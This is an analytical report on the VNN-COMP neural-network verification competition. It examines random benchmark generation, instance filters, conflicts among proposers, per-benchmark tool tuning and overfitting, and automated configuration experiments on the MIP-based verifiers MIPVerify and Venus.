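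The organisers asked for generators in 2026, but the benchmark descriptions also do not show whether the tools were scored on newly drawn instances. Only three of the descriptions in Ladner and colleagues' report mention a random seed. The collins_rul_cnn_2022 benchmark comes with a script that has an adjustable seed, vggnet16_2022 uses a seed to choose which pixels may change, and ml4acopf_2024 comes with a fixed seed. The benchmark files are public, so anyone could check by comparing the files that teams had before the deadline with the scored ones.

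### What a new seed changes

How much a new seed can reveal depends on what the generator varies. The table shows what it varies in six benchmarks from the 2026 main track, according to their proposers' descriptions. Time limits marked "about" are averages calculated from the benchmark's total.

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances | Time limit | What a new draw can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
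| acasxu_2023 | 45 | 186 | 116 s | Nothing | Networks and all ten properties |
| tinyimagenet_2024 | 1 | 200 | 100 s | Images | Network, radius and type of property |
| collins_rul_cnn_2022 | 3 | 62 | about 350 s | Data points around which the script defines local properties | Networks and the properties that apply to whole input ranges |
| tllverifybench_2023 | 32 | 32 | about 600 s | Limit on the output and direction of the inequality | Choice of networks and range of inputs |
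| metaroom_2023 | 100 | 100 | about 210 s | Not stated | Two network architectures and 20 object classes |
| sat_relu | 100 | 100 | about 100 s | Logical formulas, and with them the networks | Network type, with 50 sat and 50 unsat instances |

Every draw for tinyimagenet_2024 uses the same network. The sat_relu generator instead creates random logical formulas and translates each into a network with one hidden layer, so each draw produces new networks. These networks are artificial and all have the same simple structure.

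A benchmark can have many networks but little variety. The 100 networks in metaroom_2023 have only two architectures, with four and six layers. relusplitter_2026 has 104 networks for 120 instances, but its proposers made many of them by rewriting older networks to compute the same function in a form that is harder to verify.

The number of instances can be misleading in the same way. The traffic-sign benchmark uses three photographs for each of three networks and combines each photograph with five radii, which gives 45 instances but at most nine photographs. If a tool struggles with a photograph at a radius of 3, it will probably struggle at 5 as well, so the 45 results contain much less information than results from 45 separate photographs would. α,β-CROWN gained more than half of its final lead over Vibecheck in 2026 on this benchmark, and different photographs could have produced a noticeably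 different margin.

Successive versions of a benchmark also differ in how they divide the available time between networks and images. In 2022, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark with five large image-classification networks and 98 instances. Its successors, cifar100_2024 and tinyimagenet_2024, together have three networks and 400 instances. The change reduces the noise from the choice of images, but the results now depend on fewer networks.

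### ACAS Xu cannot be redrawn

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible turns. One property covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that the network never rate a strong turn to the left or right as the worst option.

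The benchmark contains no random choices. Its proposers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. The properties date from 2017, and developers have been able to run their tools on exactly these problems ever since. With a limit of 116 seconds per instance, the benchmark takes at most six hours, so a developer can test a new configuration on all of it overnight.

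In 2022, when randomisation became mandatory, the organisers ran the two fixed benchmarks, ACAS Xu and cifar2020, but did not score them. Müller and colleagues do not give a reason, although the new rule would explain both decisions. ACAS Xu was scored again by 2025 and was part of the main track in 2026.

A good argument for keeping some instances fixed is that if every instance changes each year, nobody can tell whether a higher solve rate reflects better tools or easier problems. The organisers kept cifar2020 in the competition after 2020 to measure the progress of the whole field. It became less useful as tools improved, and Brix and colleagues note that only a few instances remained unsolved. They suggested adding one particularly challenging benchmark to later competitions each year as a scored extra. Organisers can use a fixed benchmark to measure progress without affecting the ranking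 if they publish its results separately, as they did in 2022.

Proposers can also write new properties for the same networks. The 2026 extended track included isomorphic_acasxu_2026 and monotonic_acasxu_2026, with 50 instances each. Developers have not had years to work on these problems, but the problems will become as familiar as the old ones unless the proposers can generate new versions. A script could easily draw random flight situations and require the network's advice to stay the same under small changes. These properties would be new every time, but they would lack the practical meaning of the original ten, which describe situations that matter for safety.

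### Finite image pools and reused benchmarks

A generator that draws from a fixed collection of images can produce only a limited number of instances. The network in tinyimagenet_2024 has been in the competition since 2022. Müller and colleagues report that for 21.85% of its 10,000 test images, the network gives the correct class and an attack finds no counterexample. Plain CROWN can prove robustness for 13.51% of the images. The proposers want instances that neither the attack nor CROWN settles, which leaves 8.34%, or about 830 images.

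At 100 seconds per image, a developer can run a tool on all 830 images in about 23 hours on a single machine. If a team does this before submitting its tool, the new seed will select instances the team has already seen. Tuning on the entire pool causes less overfitting than tuning on 200 images, because the score inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of instances and would be about half as large. But the scored instances can no longer reveal the overfitting that remains.

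Teams would also learn much of the pool from the published instances alone. About 18% of the instances in cifar100_2024, which has a similar filter, have counterexamples. If the same is true of tinyimagenet_2024, about 164 of its 200 instances come from the pool of 830, and three independent yearly draws would reveal roughly half of that pool.

Benchmarks with continuous random choices do not have this problem. In collins_rul_cnn_2022, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, the perturbation size ranges from 5% to 40% and the number of perturbed inputs from 2 to 16. In lsnc_relu, a benchmark about the stability of flight controllers, each property covers a randomly chosen ring of states. Proposers of image benchmarks could similarly draw the perturbation radius at random, so that the same photograph would give a new instance each time. They could also keep some photographs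 unpublished until the final run.

Neither change would help with networks that developers have known for years. Of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, 15 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. tllverifybench_2023 would be easy to improve, because its proposer has already prepared 240 random networks. A fixed rule now picks as many of them as the time allows, which was 32 in 2026. If the choice depended on the seed instead, most of the selected networks would differ from one draw to the next.

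### Filters that remove easy instances

Brix and colleagues advise proposers to avoid instances that every tool can solve or that none can, since neither kind distinguishes between the tools. Many proposers therefore filter their instances. For cifar100_2024, tinyimagenet_2024 and vit_2023, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that plain CROWN can verify. For vit_2023, it also removed images for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample.

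Filtering with an attack can hide unsoundness. If almost every remaining instance is unsat, a tool can answer "unsat" every time and rarely be wrong. New seeds do not expose this shortcut, because the generator applies the same filter to every draw. CGDTest, which entered in 2022, shows that the risk is real. It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, and its description includes no method for proving that none exist. Müller and colleagues nevertheless list 304 unsat answers for it, as well as 41 incorrect results, and it came fifth of 11 tools.

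In 2021, the organisers kept easily attacked instances but awarded only 1 point for them instead of 10, a distinction they dropped a year later. Brix and colleagues proposed that every benchmark should contain a certain share of sat instances. The α,β-CROWN team excluded all images that the attack could break from its 2022 benchmark, but moved towards this proposal by retaining some in cifar100_2024 to catch unsound tools. According to its description, vit_2023 may fail to reveal unsound tools.

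Filtering instances with the proposer's own bounding method can raise or lower a rival tool's score. Suppose that plain CROWN proves 50 of 100 instances and the filter removes them. The proposer's tool can prove all 50 of these and 25 of the rest, while a rival with a different method proves 30 of these and 25 of the rest. Without the filter, the proposer's tool leads by 75 to 55, and the rival receives about 73 points when scores are scaled to give the best tool 100. With the filter, each tool solves 25 instances and both receive 100. If the rival instead proves 45 of the first 50 and 20 of the rest, the filter lowers its score from about 87 to 80.

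Kaulen selected the instances in the benchmark challenging_certified_training_2026 by how long one competitor, α,β-CROWN, took to solve them. Kaulen ran the tool in its standard configuration on 60,000 instances, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per instance. The benchmark contains 12 instances that took up to 10 seconds, 12 that took between 10 and 100, 18 that took more than 100, and 18 that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. This probably puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since Kaulen did not also look for instances on which the other tools failed. Selecting instances by the results of several tools would be fairer, but it would multiply the computing time. The 2,994 runs that reached the limit already took more than 830 hours.

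Such filters make it harder to generate instances on demand. The α,β-CROWN team filtered instances in advance on a machine with a GPU because the networks were so large. When the organisers enter a new seed, a script that relies on this filtering can presumably only choose from a list the proposer has already prepared. In ml4acopf_2024, a benchmark about electricity grids, the proposers adjusted the perturbation size until a simple attack failed. They describe the benchmark as robust against that attack with its fixed seed, so a new seed might produce instances that the attack solves immediately.

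Proposers can avoid discarding images by adjusting the radius for each one. In the 2022 benchmark from ETH Zurich, the script searches for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds, up to a maximum of 0.005, and uses 70% of it. The oval21 script searches for the largest radius at which an attack still fails and the smallest radius at which a simple bounding method can no longer prove robustness. It then picks the point two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger one. If the bounding method fails from 0.006 and the attack fails up to 0.012, the radius is 0.010. Neither quick method settles the resulting instance, and every correctly classified image remains usable. However, the radius depends on the attack and bounding method the proposer chose.

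### Proposers who compete and teams that vote

At least 13 of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026 came from people who also entered a tool or belonged to a group that did. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, the Stony Brook group behind Vibecheck and nnenum proposed three, and the CORA team, Kaulen and the group behind NeuralSAT proposed one each. Even when the seed is withheld, these teams know the networks in their benchmarks before anyone else does and can start developing their tools for them earlier.

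The competition's organisers, Brix and colleagues, want it to show which tools suit specialised problems, and they encourage developers of specialised tools to submit a benchmark that highlights the specialisation. FastBATLLNN, an extreme example, verifies only two-level lattice networks, and its developer, James Ferlez, also proposed the benchmark for them. In 2022 it achieved the best score on that benchmark and entered no others, so it finished ninth overall with 100 points. Its result is useful to anyone who works with such networks, and it did not distort the top of the ranking because all benchmarks were weighted equally.

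A proposal can also push rivals to improve. In 2021, the α,β-CROWN team submitted a benchmark of residual networks, whose connections skip over some layers, because many tools could handle only simpler designs. The OVAL team, whose tool did not support residual networks, skipped the benchmark and tied for third place with ERAN, which entered it. Residual networks have since appeared regularly in the competition. The benchmark therefore served its stated purpose, but it also gave an advantage to the team that proposed it and to others that already supported such networks.

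In 2021 each team could submit one benchmark. In 2022 a team could submit or endorse up to two, which allowed companies to take part without entering a tool. Teams also influence the main track by voting on it, and they have an incentive to choose problems that their tools already handle well.

The 2026 results are consistent with a preference for familiar benchmarks but do not prove it. Of the eight benchmarks with 2026 in their names, four ended up in the extended track, compared with two of the other 22. Those four were available only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format, which some tools could not yet read fully, so teams may have rejected them for that reason. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT finished in the same order in both tracks, so the vote did not decide the leading places. It mattered more for NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track and entered none of the extended benchmarks.

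## What competition entries show about tuning

A new seed prevents a team from tuning on the scored instances, but the team can still tune for the benchmark and the networks those instances come from. Brix and colleagues report that VNN-COMP 2021 allowed teams to tune their tools for each benchmark, using the instances available before the deadline. VNN-COMP 2022 still allowed this, and in practice teams could also tune for each network, because a tool can recognise a network by its statistics. The rules sections of the 2025 and 2026 reports neither allow nor forbid tuning, and several entries from those years describe it.

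Most of the evidence comes from the teams' descriptions of their own tools in each year's report. Teams have little reason to report tuning they did not do, so these descriptions are reliable when they include it, but a team that does not mention tuning may still have done some.

### How a tool recognises a network

For each instance, the organisers' system runs the team's script and passes it the network file, the property file and the time limit. Before the verifier starts, the script can open the network file and count its layers, ReLUs or parameters. These numbers are often enough to identify the network. In the 2022 benchmark of large image classifiers, two networks have 55,460 ReLUs each, but Müller and colleagues report 5.4 million parameters for one and 10.1 million for the other. All five networks in that benchmark have different parameter counts, so a script could store a separate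 configuration for each.

It can be hard to tell such a script from a sensible general rule. If one team switches off MIP for every network with more than 10 million parameters, and another switches it off only for the exact sizes of the four networks in this benchmark above that limit, their scripts behave identically on all five benchmark networks and differ only on networks that neither team has seen.

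Retraining the networks would not stop the script from recognising them, because retraining changes the weights but not the number of parameters. The script would still apply the stored configuration. This does no harm if the configuration suits networks of that size, but the gain may disappear if the configuration happened to suit the old weights. To prevent recognition, organisers would also have to vary the architecture.

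### Choosing a solving mode

MN-BaB, which came second in 2022, is the clearest case of tuning by hand. Besides its usual branch and bound, it could split the input range or pass the whole problem to a MIP solver. Its developers at ETH Zurich say they chose these modes manually for each benchmark or network type.

Much of this selection is ordinary adaptation to the type of problem. The 2022 benchmark of reinforcement-learning controllers had networks with four to eight inputs. Splitting every input range in half once gives between 16 and 256 cases, which a verifier can easily handle. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with 3,072 inputs, the same step would give 2^3072 cases. A developer who uses input splitting for the controllers but not the classifiers has therefore made a choice that will also suit new instances and most new networks of the same kinds.

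The licence requirements of the winner, α,β-CROWN, show that it also used different methods on different benchmarks. In 2021 it needed the commercial solver Gurobi for four of the nine benchmarks it entered, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. In 2022 it needed Gurobi only for a benchmark of small digit classifiers and another solver, IBM's CPLEX, only for oval21. The team must have switched these solvers on for only some benchmarks. The licence requirements do not show how it set other options, such as batch sizes and branching rules.

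NNV, from Vanderbilt University, computes a set that contains every output the network can produce and checks whether that set stays within the permitted outputs. In 2025 and 2026, its team reported tailoring the approach to each benchmark. The tool first searches for a counterexample by trying a fixed number of sample inputs. If it finds none, it computes a rough version of the output set, then a more precise one, and finally the exact set where possible. The team decides where this sequence starts for each benchmark. Starting with the rough version saves time if it is precise enough to prove the property, but wastes time if the tool always has to go on to the exact set.

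Choosing one group of settings for a whole benchmark can also keep a tool from its best possible score, because the best settings can differ between instances. ERAN, an ETH Zurich tool that tied for third place in 2021, used the same sequence of increasingly precise approximations for every instance in a benchmark. Its team acknowledged that the tool might run out of time on an instance that a more computationally intensive approximation could have solved.

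Some tuning choices fit the competition's hardware as much as its benchmarks. The GPU machine that Amazon provided in 2021 had only eight virtual CPUs. The α,β-CROWN team still found MIP, which runs on the CPU, helpful on some benchmarks. They expected it to help more on a machine with both a strong CPU and a strong GPU. ERAN's team reported that the CPU limited the GPU's performance. A user with different hardware may therefore need to divide the time limit differently between MIP and branch and bound, even for the same network.

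### Settings that affect soundness

Most settings affect only how quickly a verifier reaches an answer, but numerical precision can affect whether the answer is right. Computers round numbers, so a bound that appears slightly above zero may really be slightly below it. ERAN used 64-bit numbers and controlled the rounding so that its bounds remained valid, except in the work it passed to an outside solver. This could be up to 64 times slower than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The following year, MN-BaB's team chose between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers depending on the benchmark.

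Brix and colleagues note in their review that few or none of the submitted tools fully guard against rounding errors, and that the problem is greatest when teams choose lower precision for speed. The scoring gives teams a reason to make that choice, because a faster tool solves more instances within the time limit and a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

VERAPAK, which came tenth of 11 in 2022, had a setting that affected soundness more obviously. Its competition version tested individual points on a grid, and the team set the spacing for each benchmark. The steps were 1/256 for image classifiers and 1/1,000 of each input's range for other networks. Steps of 1/256 roughly match the brightness levels in an ordinary image file, but the competition's properties also cover all the values in between. A grid search can miss a counterexample between grid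 points, so finding no violation does not prove the property.

NNV also included a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The team's description of the tool does not list the benchmarks where NNV used it. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for NNV in 2026, but, as with rounding, the organisers would probably have missed a false proof unless another tool refuted it. A user who needs a strict proof would have to find out which method produced each answer.

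### Tools with little or no tuning

NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning. Kaulen and colleagues ranked it second of seven tools in the 2025 competition, and it came fourth in 2026. The developers' claim does not rule out overfitting, because they may have chosen the default settings and methods after seeing results on earlier benchmarks.

NeuralSAT has the same commit hash in the 2025 and 2026 reports. The 2026 hash may be left over from the previous year, but if both entries are correct, the team submitted an unchanged version, and its 2026 result is a useful test of how well an older tool copes with newer benchmarks. It solved 2,637 of the 3,373 main-track instances, or 78%, but the organisers also counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples. At 150 points each, the penalties equalled the points for 1,410 correct answers. Some of the errors may have arisen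 because in 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the permitted range, and an unchanged tool would not have been adapted to this.

Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports only one adjustment for particular benchmarks, a smaller batch size for those with large networks. Agate finished last, but its counterexamples had a bug, so we can't tell from its rank how much this light tuning hurt its result.

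Other teams built the choice of method into the tool. In 2021, OVAL switched to splitting inputs for networks with few inputs, and chose between faster and more precise bounding methods as it ran. Marabou ran a MIP encoding on some processors and its own procedure on the rest. Running both at once avoids having to predict which will be faster, but each method gets only some of the processors.

| Tool | Year and place | What the team reported choosing for each benchmark |
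|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 2021, tied for 3rd of 12 | One sequence of approximations for all instances |
| MN-BaB | 2022, 2nd of 11 | Solving mode and numerical precision |
| VERAPAK | 2022, 10th of 11 | Spacing of the search grid |
| PyRAT | 2025, 3rd of 7 | Solving mode and type of approximation |
| NNV | 2025, 5th of 7; 2026, 5th of 13 | Starting point and order of the analysis |
| Agate | 2026, 13th of 13 | Batch size for large networks |
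| NeuralSAT | 2025, 2nd of 7; 2026, 4th of 13 | Nothing |

Teams that reported choices for individual benchmarks finished anywhere from second place to last place, and the one team that reported no tuning did better than most of them. These results don't show that tuning is useless, because the tools also use different methods and support different networks, and these differences could easily outweigh the effect of their settings.

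### Competition versions of the tools

Developers often recommend a different version of their tool from the one that wins the competition. The α,β-CROWN team published separate repositories for its 2022, 2025 and 2026 entries. The team notes in each that it is only for reproducing the competition results and that users should take the main version for other purposes. The developers of ERAN and MN-BaB gave similar advice. In 2026, five of the 13 tools came from repositories with the year in their names.

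A separate repository for the competition entry preserves the exact code that the organisers ran, so others can repeat the experiment while development continues elsewhere. Having one is not evidence of overfitting. However, a user who installs the main version cannot assume that it will perform as well as the competition entry, because it may lack the settings the team prepared for a benchmark similar to the user's problem.

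Some entries are harder to examine. The version of VeriNet that came third in 2022 is not public, and its team linked to an older version instead. PyRAT, third in both 2025 and 2026, is closed source, although researchers can obtain a free licence. A public competition repository lets anyone look for stored configurations and run the tool on new networks, so outsiders don't have to rely on the team's own description.

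### Vibecheck: a new tool in second place

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a competitive verifier, in only two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main-track instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Vibecheck uses established techniques along with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

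The same two people were also on the team behind nnenum, an older verifier that came 11th with 489.3 points, compared with Vibecheck's 2,278.6. The tools' designs can explain much of this gap, but the people involved cannot. nnenum runs on CPUs and was entered in only half of the main-track benchmarks, whereas Vibecheck uses a GPU and was entered in all of them. The final score is a sum over benchmarks, so a tool entered in only half of them can earn at most half of the maximum.

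Supporting so many benchmarks used to take a lot of work. In 2022, 18 teams registered a tool but only 11 submitted one, and Brix and colleagues suspected that the work of supporting the file formats and the variety of benchmarks discouraged many teams. A coding assistant reduces that work, which helps newcomers. It also makes tuning easier, because a developer can have it try many code changes and keep those that solve more known instances.

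Ladner and colleagues' report lists Vibecheck's techniques but does not explain how the developers used the known instances. It refers readers to a blog post by Bak for the development process. The schedule suggests that the developers had plenty of instances to work with. Many of the main-track benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier. Proposers submitted the new ones between April and June 2026, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July. Bak was also familiar with the competition, since VNN-COMP lists him as one of its two general chairs for 2026.

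Developers can use known instances to find bugs or to decide which code changes to keep, and only the second use risks overfitting. If a tool reports that a property holds when an earlier competition produced a valid counterexample, the tool has a bug, and fixing it also makes the tool more reliable on new problems. If a developer keeps a code change because the tool then solves three more known instances, some of that gain may be luck. Selecting code changes this way probably inflates scores more than tuning settings does, because rewriting part of the code can change results more than adjusting a step size.

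The extended track provides some evidence that Vibecheck's success does not depend on benchmarks that have been public for years. Four of the track's six benchmarks were new in 2026 and available only in the new property format. Vibecheck scored 574 out of a possible 600, an average of 95.7 per benchmark, compared with 94.9 in the main track. But these scores are relative to the best tool, and the developers could still see instances from the new benchmarks before the deadline. The result is therefore little evidence of how Vibecheck would perform on a benchmark that nobody had prepared for.

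### SuperSimple as a baseline

Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly because state-of-the-art verifiers are complicated to configure. The tool shows what someone without expert knowledge could achieve with an attack and two standard bounding methods. If it solves instances faster than an advanced verifier, that verifier may be doing unnecessary work or using poor settings.

| Main track, 2026 | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
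|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 | 665.3 |
| Instances solved | 3,164 | 3,108 | 1,551 |
| Counterexamples found (sat) | 1,182 | 1,161 | 1,007 |
| Properties proved (unsat) | 1,982 | 1,947 | 544 |
| Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | 1 | 0 | 14 |

SuperSimple solved about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN but scored 28% as high. One reason is that it had results on only 17 benchmarks, by Ladner and colleagues' count. It also lost 2,100 points before scaling for its 14 errors, as many points as 210 correct answers would earn.

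The gap is much smaller for counterexamples than for proofs. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. A simple attack is evidently enough for most of the sat instances in these benchmarks, so tuning can do little to improve those results. Most of the leaders' advantage comes from proofs, where the choice of bounds, branching rule and solving mode matters most.

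However, the missing proofs do not measure the value of tuning. SuperSimple has no branch and bound, so it has to stop when its bounds are inconclusive. It also ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors but no GPU, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had one. A closer comparison would be to run α,β-CROWN on the same machine with its default settings, and then with the settings its team submitted.

Kaulen selected instances for challenging_certified_training_2026 by running α,β-CROWN 60,000 times in its standard configuration, and the results give an idea of how strong those defaults are. Judging by the accuracy of the six classifiers, about 36,700 runs used correctly classified photographs, and the rest were trivial. The tool reached the 1,000-second limit in 2,994 runs. Even if all of these used correctly classified photographs, it settled about 92% of the non-trivial cases.

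α,β-CROWN therefore does not depend on special settings to be useful. These networks were favourable to it, though, because Kaulen trained them in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. The limit was also ten times the 100 seconds per instance in cifar100_2024, and tuning can make more difference when time is short.

### Why scores do not reveal the amount of overfitting

To measure overfitting, researchers would need to run each tool with both its default and submitted settings, on both known and new instances. VNN-COMP publishes results only for the submitted settings on the scored instances. A tool that solves 140 of 200 instances might have solved 139 or only 90 with its default settings.

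The organisers could obtain one of the missing results by running every tool a second time with its default settings. Teams could run both configurations on the known instances themselves. Defining a default is difficult, because a team could store its settings for each benchmark in the main program and call the result automatic.

α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. In at least two of those years, 2022 and 2025, teams fixed their settings before the final test sets became public, so it could not have won by storing answers to known instances, the most extreme explanation of its success. But its settings may still have suited the known networks particularly well, and its team may have had more time for tuning than its rivals.

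### Comparing one year with the next

Tuning also makes the field's progress hard to measure. When researchers run tools tuned for one year's benchmarks on another year's, the comparison can understate or overstate progress. Suppose an old tool, tuned for an old benchmark, solved 72 of its 100 instances. A new tool solves 70 with its default settings but would solve 80 with suitable ones. Comparing the old tool's result with the new tool's default result makes the field appear to have gone backwards by two instances, although the new tool could solve eight more than the old one. Running the old tool on a new benchmark has the opposite effect. If the old tool solves 60 instances with its defaults but could solve 68 with tuning, and the new tool solves 76 after tuning, progress appears to be 16 instances instead of eight.

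Lack of tuning was less of a problem with cifar2020, the nearly solved set that the organisers repeated in 2021 and 2022, because every team could prepare for it. But teams had also seen the repeated instances before, so some of the improvement could come from tuning to those particular images.

The organisers proposed carrying forward only one old benchmark a year because bringing back all of them would burden participants too much. They also suggested that stricter limits on tuning would make results on old benchmarks more representative, since a tool that chooses its own settings needs no special preparation for them. Ladner and colleagues still list scored benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for future competitions.

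### The case for tuning and how to restrict it

VNN-COMP's organisers had a good reason to let teams tune their tools, because untuned results can mislead too. A strong method may appear to fail if it is run in the wrong solving mode, although an expert could easily have chosen the right one.

To help users without such an expert, Brix and colleagues mainly propose restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, which would give developers an incentive to automate the choice. Restricting it on only some benchmarks seems better, because teams could still show their best results on the rest and users could see which tools do well without preparation.

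A ban alone would be difficult to enforce because a script can easily recognise a network. The organisers' further suggestion, to generate random networks as well as random properties, addresses this problem. If the architectures also varied, stored configurations would be useless, and a team would need rules that work for networks it has not seen. However, randomly generated networks may not resemble the ones users want to verify. Training new networks of different sizes on a real task would be more realistic but would take more computation.

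The time limits encourage a different kind of tuning, which random networks would not prevent. Because each instance has its own limit and an unsolved instance carries no penalty, the best strategy is to keep trying until time runs out. Suppose a tool solves 58 of 100 instances within 20 seconds each, averaging 9 seconds. It solves two more in 60 seconds each and reaches the limit of 100 seconds on the other 40. The full run takes about 77 minutes and solves 60 instances. If the tool gave up on each instance after 20 seconds, it would solve 58 in about 23 minutes. The competition rewards the first strategy, but a company with thousands of photographs to check may prefer the second. Brix and colleagues proposed a single time limit for the whole benchmark, which would encourage developers to make tools recognise hopeless instances early.

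The organisers also considered accepting new tools throughout the year and testing them on the latest benchmarks. Researchers could then compare a new method with the best existing tools without waiting for the next competition. But the scored instances would already be public, so teams could tune on them before submitting. Drawing a new seed for each submission would prevent this, but they would then have to rerun the older tools on the new instances to keep the comparison fair.

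## Controlled experiments on configuring verifiers

Controlled experiments on a single verifier can separate the effect of its settings from the strength of its method, which competition results cannot do. In most of these experiments, an automatic search chooses the settings instead of the developer, so the amount of tuning is known and others can repeat it.

### How automated configuration works

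A configurator is a program that searches for good settings for another program. Researchers give it that program, a list of settings with their permitted values, a set of training instances and a goal, such as a low average running time. The configurator tries configurations on the training instances and returns the best one it finds. The researchers then run that configuration on separate test instances.

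A complex tool has too many configurations to try them all, so the configurator SMAC runs some of them and builds a statistical model that predicts running time from the settings. It uses the predictions to pick promising configurations, runs those, and updates the model. According to König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, the model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Decision trees can handle settings that have no numerical order, such as a choice between several solving strategies.

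A single configuration works well only if the instances are similar enough for the same settings to suit most of them. If they are not, the program Hydra can build a portfolio of configurations that complement each other. Hydra runs SMAC repeatedly and adds a configuration after each round. It judges a candidate by how much it would improve the portfolio, so being slower than the portfolio on some instances does not count against the candidate.

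Suppose the portfolio solves one instance in 10 seconds and another in 100. Candidate A takes 90 and 20 seconds, respectively, and candidate B takes 12 and 80. B has the better average on its own, 46 seconds against 55. But adding A would reduce the portfolio's average from 55 seconds to 15, while adding B would reduce it only to 45, so Hydra chooses A.

The simplest way to use a portfolio is to run all its configurations in parallel and stop when one finds an answer. This avoids having to predict which configuration will be fastest, but it uses more processors. Running four configurations for 20 seconds, each on its own processor core, uses a total of 80 seconds of CPU time.

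### Tuning two verifiers based on mixed-integer programming

König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn used SMAC and Hydra to tune two verifiers that rely on MIP. MIPVerify searches for the smallest change to an image that gives it a wrong label, and tightens the bounds beforehand so that fewer ReLUs remain undecided. Venus uses dependencies between ReLUs to rule out cases. The developers of both tools had left the underlying solver, Gurobi, at its default settings. The researchers selected 62 Gurobi settings to tune.

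The researchers used two classifiers for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. One was SDPdMLPA, a network trained for robustness that is especially hard to verify, and the other was mnistnet, from the Venus repository. For each classifier, they took 184 random images for tuning and set aside the other 9,816 for testing. Half of the 184 were training instances, and the other half were validation instances, which they used to discard configurations that did not improve the portfolio.

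The third problem set was ACAS Xu, with 20 instances for tuning and 152 for testing. The researchers tuned only Venus on it, because MIPVerify's default configuration reached the limit of 38,400 CPU seconds on more than 80% of the instances. When every configuration times out on the same instances, the results don't show which configuration is better.

Hydra ran for four rounds, each with two 24-hour runs of SMAC, for a total of 192 hours per portfolio plus validation time. Each portfolio could contain up to four configurations.

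| Verifier and problem set | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | Penalised CPU time, default | Penalised CPU time, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 s | 8,478 s |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 s | 1,844 s |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 s | 636 s |
| Venus, mnistnet | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 s | 272 s |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 s | 443 s |

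Penalised CPU time is an average that counts each timeout as ten times the time limit and leaves out instances that none of the compared approaches solved. The portfolio reduced both penalised CPU time and timeouts in every row, but the improvement in CPU time looks much more impressive.

The timeout penalty explains most of this difference. On SDPdMLPA, the portfolio for MIPVerify solved 378 instances on which the default timed out, and timed out on 108 that the default solved. Each timeout adds 384,000 seconds to the total, so 270 fewer timeouts lower the average by about 12,000 seconds. That is roughly the whole gap between the two averages, so the gap is little evidence of a difference in speed on instances that both solve.

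VNN-COMP counts only instances solved within the time limit, and by that measure the gains range from 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points. However, the experiment's limits were 4 to 10.7 hours of CPU time per instance. A faster configuration could make a larger difference under a limit of 100 seconds.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. König's headline result for MIPVerify on SDPdMLPA is a 4.7-fold improvement over Gurobi running on 32 cores. On a single core, the default configuration used about half as much penalised CPU time, and the portfolio improved on that by a factor of 2.4. For Venus, the largest improvement, more than tenfold, was also on SDPdMLPA, for which the tool's developers had not published recommended settings. On the other two problem sets, where the baseline used the developers' settings for Venus, the improvements were about sevenfold and threefold.

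Part of the gain for Venus may come from a change of solving mode. Venus normally adds its own cuts (extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations) and switches off some of Gurobi's. The researchers turned off Venus's cuts in the portfolio so that the search could use all of Gurobi's settings. They compared the result with Venus in its normal mode, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the search alone.

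### Whether the gains carried over to new instances

The MNIST test images were new, but the networks were the ones used for tuning. The gains therefore carried over from 184 images to thousands of others for the same classifier. A random draw from a VNN-COMP image benchmark provides the same kind of new instance. The results do not show whether the settings would suit another classifier.

The reported percentages appear to cover all 10,000 images, including the 184 used for tuning. For example, the portfolio for MIPVerify timed out on 1,496 images, exactly 14.96% of 10,000. This overlap is too small to explain the result on SDPdMLPA. At its overall timeout rate, the default would have timed out on about 32 of the tuning images. Even if the portfolio solved all of them, more than 230 of the 270 additional solved instances would come from other images.

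ACAS Xu offers a partial test on new networks, because the 20 tuning instances cover at most 20 of its 45 networks. But König does not report results for the other networks separately, and the portfolio solved only one more instance than the default. The tuning instances also make up 12% of the 172 instances in the plotted results, so this evidence is weaker than the MNIST results.

König reports test results but no matching results for the training instances. The experiment can therefore show that tuning helped on new images, but not how much of the gain on the training instances was lost.

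### Why a single configuration often failed

The researchers built portfolios because no single configuration significantly improved the average CPU time. König reports that a configuration could be 500 times faster than the default on one instance but time out on another that the default solved.

A developer who saw only the first instance would naturally adopt the new configuration. If the benchmark contained many instances like the second, the tool would then solve fewer of them than before. A large speedup on a few known instances is therefore poor evidence that a configuration is better on the whole benchmark, even when the speedup is far too large to be measurement error, because the developer does not know how common such instances are.

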